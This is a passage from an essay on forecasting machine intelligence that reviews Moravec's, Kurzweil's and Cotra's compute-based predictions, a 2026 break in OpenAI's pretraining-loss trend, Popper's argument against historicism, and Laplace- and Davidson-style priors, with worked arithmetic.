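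Part of the explanation is that training a mind takes much more computing than running it. Moravec recognized this and suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers, then copy the results into every robot. Such a supercomputer would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, within a factor of ten of outside estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4. But he misjudged the economics. He thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to "develop one ersatz-human" when real humans were cheap. Companies now spend far more than that on training because millions of customers can use the same model.

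Moravec's argument also assumed that AI improves about as fast as researchers' computers do. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the article, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computers Moravec meant. Hanson pointed out that if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed up AI. Moravec's assumption has held up better than McCarthy's. Neural networks, an old idea, began to work well once researchers had much more computing power, though better algorithms and vast collections of text also helped.

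### Kurzweil's route to 2029

Ray Kurzweil used the same kind of curve but a higher estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020. He argued that the growth of computing was accelerating, and that whenever one technology reached its limits, another replaced it, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes.

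Kurzweil allowed about another decade for the software. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected scientists to scan the brain in ever finer detail and copy its methods, so that a machine would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that a machine would pass by the end of 2029. Under their rules, three judges interview each candidate for two hours, a much harder test than the five-minute chats Turing described.

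The hardware forecast was too optimistic. The $999 card of 2025 falls short of 2 × 10¹⁶ by a factor of about 350 in ordinary arithmetic and about 20 at the lowest precision it offers. The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown more slowly than in the late 1990s instead of accelerating, and on graphics chips it takes more than two years to double. Companies also developed the software differently than forecast, by training language models on text instead of copying the brain in detail.

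Scorers disagree widely about Kurzweil's other predictions. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and rated 127 (86%) correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Stuart Armstrong accepted somewhat less than half of his predictions for 2009. A later group accepted only about a quarter of those for 2019 and rejected about two-thirds. Luu, who scored other predictions by a stricter rule, counted 7% as correct. The volunteers' verdicts are more believable than Kurzweil's because he had an obvious interest in a high score.

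Many of his wrong predictions were about people's habits. He expected people to dictate most of their text by 2009, but nearly everyone was still typing then. A forecaster can use a price curve to predict when dictation software will be affordable, but not whether people in a shared office will want to talk to their computers. This kind of mistake matters less when predicting when a machine will pass a Turing test, because that doesn't require many people to change how they live.

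### Cotra's biological yardsticks

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that applied the method much more carefully. She wanted to estimate when people would develop transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky, who worked with her, called her report the most informative forecast he knew of.

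Her model predicts that someone can afford to train such a system once

S × P × G ≥ R,

where S is the largest training budget in dollars, P the number of operations a dollar buys, and G the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020. R is the number of operations that training would have needed with 2020 algorithms. Cotra extended trends for S, P and G. For R she treated the brain as proof that some amount of computing is enough, and as Epoch AI explains, she used six yardsticks because nobody knows which amount to count.

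The lifetime yardstick counts the operations one brain performs while growing up. A rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years) gives 10²⁴ operations. Cotra raised this figure to allow for engineers' designs being far less efficient than nature's. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives her resulting median as about 10²⁸ and notes that she put only 5% weight on this yardstick.

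The evolution yardstick counts what all animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared. Most of those animals were tiny, so she assumed about 10²¹ alive at a time, each doing 10⁴ operations a second, for about 10¹⁶ seconds:

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹.

The other four yardsticks lie mostly between these. One uses the size of the genome, and three are based on training a network about as powerful as a brain. Those three differ in how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well. Raising that time from a second to an hour multiplies the computation required by 3,600. Cotra assigned a 10% probability to all six yardsticks being much too low.

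The lifetime and evolution yardsticks differ by a factor of 10¹³, or about 43 doublings, so they give dates about 43 years apart if affordable training compute doubles every year. The transistor example was off by about five years over half a century, so the uncertainty about how much compute is required is much larger than ordinary noise in the trend.

Forecasters usually treat the computing needed to repeat evolution's search as a maximum, whereas Whyte treated his figure of a million years as a minimum. A maximum is easier to defend, because if repeating that search is certain to work, no one should need more computing than it takes.

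The search might not work a second time, though. Humans may have evolved through extraordinary luck, and people can only exist to ask the question on a planet where the search succeeded. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* also points out that Cotra's total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the weather, food and predators that animals evolved with. The total is therefore not a firm upper limit, although 10⁴¹ is so large that most people who expect machine intelligence this century expect it to need far less computation.

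Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised a broader objection in 2021. He argued that machines and brains use computing so differently that the amount one needs is hardly evidence about the other. Similarly, nobody could work out an aeroplane's energy use from a bird's. Cotra partly addresses this objection by using several yardsticks, which cover many possible ratios between what machines and brains need. But she still assumes that the amount a machine needs probably lies within a range suggested by biology.

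Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast put the median date for transformative AI around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She made this revision mainly because she had lowered her estimate of what was required, rather than because of new data on chip prices. She had decided that AI able to automate AI research might be enough, and that training on short tasks might go further than she had thought. In 2023 she gave a date of about 2036 for a slightly different target, machines able to do 99% of remote jobs.

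Cotra also underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. She assumed that the computing needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, but researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the computing needed by a factor of 16, and halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000.

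The assumed rate of efficiency gains affects whether anyone has already passed the lifetime yardstick. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). After six years of gains at Epoch AI's rate, 10²⁶ operations are equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁸ at 2020 efficiency, above Cotra's median of 10²⁸. At the rate she assumed, they are equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁶, well below her median. If the faster rate is right and these models aren't transformative, the lifetime yardstick was probably too low.

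### A break in the trend in 2026

All of these forecasts assume that the slope of the trend stays roughly the same. Farmer and Lafond found that breaks in cost trends were not common or large enough to ruin their forecasts, but AI trends have recently had several breaks in quick succession.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which they learn from a huge body of text. The measure, log-perplexity, is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted AI companies to use this measure when agreeing on shared safety limits.

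Cotra had by then moved to METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. At the new rate, it falls as far in the nine months to November as it would have in more than five years at the old rate.

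Which line to extend depends on what caused the change in slope. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the average slope since 2022, roughly 0.05 a year, may be a better guide than either line. A further fall of 0.5 would take about 23 years on the old line, ten on the average and three on the new line. The same data can therefore give forecasts up to about 20 years apart, depending on the starting point chosen.

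The measurement is open to question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces partway through the series, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts there was one, but OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later widened its estimate of the speed-up to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the lines. Anthropic's models seem to show a similar but less distinct change.

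Log-perplexity also misses much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

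Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on that index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. This break came roughly when companies began training models to reason at length. Techkoll reports that neither this index nor METR's own shows a break in 2026 to match the one in log-perplexity. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long written answers, a skill that raises index scores but that log-perplexity doesn't measure.

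Someone who extended the capability index in early 2024, or log-perplexity in early 2026, would have underestimated the next year of progress on that measure. The error formula understates this risk because it assumes a constant drift. Suppose a trend has a drift of 0.1 a year, with K = 0.1 and m = 20, and the drift doubles just after the forecast. After ten years the forecast is off by 1.0, which is 2.6 of the formula's standard deviations. A trend can also slow. *METR Time Horizons* describes the length of tasks that AI can complete as growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but forecasts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' computing.

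### The forecasts in late 2026

The table separates what each forecaster expected of computing from what they expected of machine intelligence.

| Forecast | Computing | Machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998): hardware for humanlike robots in the 2020s | Roughly right | No robot matches a person so far |
| Kurzweil (1999 and 2005): $1,000 brain by about 2020, Turing test by 2029 | Too optimistic | Open for three more years |
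| Cotra (2020): transformative AI by about 2050, as a median | Underestimated progress in algorithms | Open |

Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 looks much more plausible now than it did in 1999, and it is close to the dates many forecasters give today. His reasoning has held up less well, since cheap hardware arrived later than he expected and brain scans turned out to be unnecessary. If a machine passes his test on time, he will deserve credit for the date, but his success would be poor evidence that others should forecast the same way.

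Moravec predicted the cost of computers well, but his claim about what they would then be able to do was always uncertain. A $1,000 machine that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second can run a capable language model, which is more than most people expected in 1998, but it can't control a robot that cooks and cleans as well as a person does.

Cotra's median can't be judged right or wrong yet, and an early arrival would not refute it, because she spread her probability over many decades. In 2022 she gave a 15% probability of transformative AI by 2030, which will be the first of her dated probabilities that can be scored. Its Brier score will be 0.02 if the technology has not arrived by then and 0.72 if it has.

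## What a record of past forecasts can prove

The record of past forecasts is too weak to show either that today's forecasts of machine intelligence will fail or that a person with enough imagination can see a century ahead. People often draw the first conclusion from failed forecasts, such as Simon's that machines would be capable of any human work by 1980 and Good's that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by 2000. Others cite Butler or Bernal as proof of the second.

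### Earlier failures

If a technology has not been built yet, every forecast that it would exist by now has failed. Every prediction that a computer would be world chess champion before April 1997 was wrong, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov the next month. The failed forecasts of human-level machine intelligence therefore show that the forecasters were too optimistic, but they add little to the evidence that it remains far off.

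The record supports different conclusions about whether today's forecasters are also too optimistic, depending on which past forecasts theirs are compared with. No forecast that set a deadline for human-level machine intelligence has come true so far. Several forecasts about particular abilities, such as chess and conversation, came true decades late. By contrast, forecasters in 2021 and 2022 predicted AI test scores that were too low. A new forecast of machine intelligence could belong to any of these three groups, and only the third is a reason to move its date earlier rather than later.

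In 1957 Simon had a handful of programs and a few years of results, while a forecaster today has decades of measurements and can try out the machines. This difference is a good reason to give Simon's failure less weight when judging today's forecasts. But better evidence doesn't guarantee better forecasts, as the superforecasters' errors of 2022 showed.

Muehlhauser faced the same problem when he asked what past studies implied for his colleagues' forecasts at Open Philanthropy. Many of them had trained in calibration and knew to start from base rates, unlike most earlier forecasters. But they wrote their questions quickly, often about events with no clear base rate, whereas Tetlock had chosen his questions very carefully. Muehlhauser concluded that even a very well-designed study may be hard to apply to a different group of forecasters.

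### Remembered successes

Suppose 1,000 writers each make ten bold forecasts, and all of them are guessing, with a one-in-ten chance of being right each time. The average writer gets one right. The chance of getting at least four right is about 0.0128, so luck alone produces

1,000 × 0.0128 ≈ 13

writers with four or more successes. If readers a century later remember only those 13, they will seem to have had remarkable vision. On ten new forecasts, however, they would average one success, like everyone else.

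Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 writers have real insight and are right three times in ten. About 18 of them get at least four forecasts right, along with 12 lucky guessers. A remembered writer then has about a 59% chance of having real insight, compared with 5% for a writer picked at random. Being remembered is therefore some evidence of insight in this example, but the remembered writers would average only 2.2 correct forecasts in their next ten, about half the four they needed to be remembered.

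A forecaster's reasons can help separate insight from luck. Bernal was right about joining nerves to machines for the reason he gave, that nerve impulses are electrical. Butler did not explain how machines would come to speak, so his correct forecast is weaker evidence of insight.

### Popper's argument

Bernal admitted that an unforeseen discovery could upset his forecasts. Karl Popper thought that such discoveries made it impossible to predict human history at all. His target was historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws or trends that people can use to predict its course. Marxism was his main example. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument from Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). It has five steps:

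1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the course of human history.
4. Therefore, there can be no theory of history that makes predictions as physics does.
5. Therefore, historicism has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

The first step of Popper's argument is hard to deny, as nuclear fission showed, so the argument depends on the second. Popper defended that step by saying that people can't know today what they will only discover tomorrow. *Can we predict the future course of history?* notes that he accepted this was not a logical proof. Elsewhere he offered a longer, logical proof that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He credited the technique to Turing, who had described it to him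 in about 1950.

Turing published his fifty-year forecast about machine conversation in the same year, 1950. The two ideas are compatible, because Turing predicted that people would learn to write a suitable program but did not claim to know what the program would be.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things nobody knows yet, then nobody knows them. The article compares this to a professor who tells students they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor is right, but hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that unexpected discoveries will probably continue, but it bases this on experience rather than logic.

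People can forecast some things about a discovery without knowing its content. Some people predicted television before anyone knew how to build it. Forecasters can also give probabilities. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) cites an AI Impacts estimate that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. With 170 such conjectures, a forecaster would expect about one solution a year without knowing any of the proofs. But the rate can change, and it may now be too low, because AI helped to settle two famous conjectures in October and November 2026.

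Forecasters can sometimes predict limits as well. Anyone who understood the conservation of energy in 1905 could have ruled out T. Baron Russell's plan to get the world's power from water. But a predicted limit is only as reliable as the theory behind it. Whyte's million-year minimum for making a mammal rested on a mistaken theory of heredity.

Popper's defenders and critics disagree most about trends. Max Daniel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that predicting AI is harder than predicting the climate in 2100 but is the same kind of problem. Masrani replied that climate forecasts use physical laws, which always hold, while AI forecasts use trends, which can stop. For example, a child who grows a foot between the ages of one and two will not keep growing at that rate until fifty.

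The difference is real, but Masrani overstates it. The climate in 2100 also depends on how much fuel people burn, and therefore on inventions such as cheap solar panels. Masrani accepts extending trends for a while, but says it is nonsensical to predict that artificial general intelligence will arrive within fifty years. His argument is a good reason not to be certain of that prediction, but it does not rule out giving it a probability, as Farmer and Lafond did with their cost forecasts.

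Popper limited his conclusion to developments that depend on new knowledge, and allowed predictions of what would happen under stated conditions. Machine intelligence depends heavily on new knowledge, so his warning applies to forecasts about it. This applies equally to people who are certain that machine intelligence won't arrive this century, because they are also predicting what researchers will and won't discover.

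### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely for that chance. The resulting rule of succession estimates the chance of another success as the observed success rate after adding one success and one failure to the record.

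Forecasters can apply the same rule to something that has never happened. After n years of failure, the chance of failing again next year is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of failing for m more years is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

so the chance of success within m years is

m / (n + m + 1).

If AI research began at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, it has gone 70 years without producing human-level machine intelligence. The chance of success in the next 20 years is then 20/91, or about 22%. The table shows how this answer changes with the start date and the unit of trial.

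| Unit of trial | Start | Chance by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1863, Butler's letter | 11% |
| One year | 1956, Dartmouth workshop | 22% |
| One month | 1956, Dartmouth workshop | 22% |
| One year | 2000, roughly when brain-scale computing became affordable | 43% |
| One researcher's work for a year | 1956, with total work growing 11% a year | 88% |

Changing the unit from years to months makes almost no difference after 70 years. Counting years of researchers' work instead makes a large difference because, if that work grows 11% a year, people will do about seven times as much AI research in the next 20 years as they have done so far. Davidson rejects this unit because it ignores diminishing returns. If the first million years of work have failed, one more year is unlikely to be as informative as the first.

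The rule also gives absurd answers at the start of a project. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that someone applying the rule at Dartmouth would have put the probability of success at 50% within a year and 91% within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for one month. Someone using Laplace's rule would expect it to stand for about another month, although most buildings last far longer.

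### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to correct the rule by adding a little knowledge about how long ambitious research usually takes. He calls the results semi-informative priors. A prior is the probability a forecaster starts with before considering further evidence. Besides the start date and the unit of trial, the forecaster chooses the chance of success in the first trial and how quickly to lower that chance after failures.

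If the first-trial chance is 1/N and the forecaster keeps Laplace's single imaginary success, the chance of success within m trials after n failures is

m / (N + n + m − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson prefers an N of 300, which gives a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years. After 70 years without success, the chance of success by 2046 is 20/389, or about 5%.

He chose this value by comparing AI with four reference classes. The table also shows the chance by 2046 that each class would imply, counting in years from 1956.

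| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50 | 0.6% to 14% |
| Major technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 11% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 9% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 8% |

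Davidson considers the first class the most relevant, but it has a selection effect. His list of 11 successful research efforts, which had a median completion time of 75 years, leaves out efforts that have not yet succeeded. The conjectures have the best data but are the least like AI. He thinks other people could reasonably choose values at least three times higher or lower than his.

Past failure has little effect on an estimate that was low from the beginning. A visitor to an unfamiliar country who first put the daily chance of rain at 1/2 would lower it to 1/12 after ten dry days, while one who started at 1/50 would lower it only to 1/60. Similarly, if the chance of achieving machine intelligence in the first year was put at 1/300, seventy years without it lower the chance of success within the next twenty years from 6.3% to 5.1%. These failures are strong evidence against forecasts of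 quick success but weak evidence against forecasts that it would take centuries.

Davidson also counted trials in other ways. Under his central assumptions, the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036 was about 4% when each trial was a year, 8% when each was a 1% increase in the total research done so far, and 15% when each was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to train one system. After combining these estimates and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI was impossible, he settled on 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

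Davidson's computing estimate depended on future spending. His cautious case assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. Trials of this kind have therefore come faster than the cautious case assumed, which would raise the estimate for 2036.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the method useless because the "first trial" has no clear meaning. Nobody could have built a general AI in 1956, when so many earlier steps were missing. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After about fifty years, these models gave annual chances of success within a factor of two of his simpler model's. The results were close partly because the multi-step models did not assume a particular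 number of remaining steps. Someone with good evidence that many steps remain should expect a much lower chance.

### When direct evidence matters more

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems can do. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had succeeded. Such a person would miss a great deal. For example, at the end of 1996, someone counting the years since Simon and Newell's 1957 chess prediction would have seen 39 failures, and Laplace's rule would have put a computer's chance of beating the champion in 1997 at 1/41. But Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov in February 1996, although it lost the match. Anyone who followed chess had good reason to put the chance far above 2%.

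Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine such evidence with a prior:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the forecast were true than if it were false. Suppose recent progress in AI is ten times as likely if human-level machine intelligence arrives by 2046 as if it doesn't. The 5% estimate then rises to about 35%, and Laplace's 22% to about 74%. If the ratio is two, the estimates rise to about 10% and 36%.

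People who agree about the prior can still disagree about the ratio. A forecaster who thinks that proving famous theorems requires most of what people mean by intelligence will choose a high one. Another may choose a lower one, remembering that many researchers once thought the same about chess. Playing ratings for both people and chess programs at least gave a clear measure of how far computers had to go. Nobody has an equally good measure of how far computers are from doing nearly all intellectual work.

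Direct evidence can lower an estimate too. In 2021 Davidson warned that his near-term figures were too high, because existing systems plainly lacked many human abilities. He calculated that his estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if there were no artificial general intelligence by 2025. None arrived by then, but the systems of 2026 are much more capable than those he was describing, so the lower figure now leaves out a lot of evidence for a higher estimate.

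### Disagreements about technological history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about AI's future depend less on technical facts than on beliefs about how technology has developed. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Transformationalists disagree about whether the change is inevitable or only likely. Some skeptics make their own long-range forecasts, while others think such forecasts are not worth making.

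According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, even if only by assumption: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether people could recognize it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stagnate. They think none of the answers can be proved scientifically.

The long argument between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a forecaster who studies growth curves, supports them on the last question. Kurzweil expects technology as a whole to keep growing exponentially. Modis thinks it follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. The two are hard to tell apart in early data, because a standard S-curve at a tenth of its final height is only 10% below the matching exponential. Modis himself had trouble finding the ceiling when he fitted an S-curve to internet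 use in 2005. He expected use to level off at around 72% of the population, but in the United States it is now about 92%.

Fisher and Severini are also right that long-term trends alone do not make AI's effects inevitable. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal production to support a law of accelerating progress, and predicted that by 2025 the curve would become "a straight line to infinity". Progress in 2025 was not infinite, and the growth of coal production is no reason to expect thinking machines, even if the date looks impressive during an AI boom.

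Skeptics are less convincing when they say transformationalists must show that technology will keep growing exponentially. Machine intelligence requires only enough progress to reach a certain level, and an S-curve can pass that level before it flattens. Kurzweil has replied to Modis in much the same way, saying that the two disagree only about when the curves will level off. Skeptics who expect progress to stop just short of human ability are also making a forecast, and they need evidence for it.

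Technical evidence can also settle more than Fisher and Severini suggest. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI trained on human behaviour may only copy people, not surpass them. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is strong evidence against his argument in mathematics, but weaker evidence in management or design, where answers are harder to check.

Belief in a forecast can also affect whether it comes true. Fisher and Severini warn that companies and governments will race to build artificial general intelligence if they consider it inevitable, much as Butler thought competition would keep people improving machines. If they do, an accurate date would be partly a result of the forecast's influence, and so weaker evidence that the forecaster understood how technology develops.
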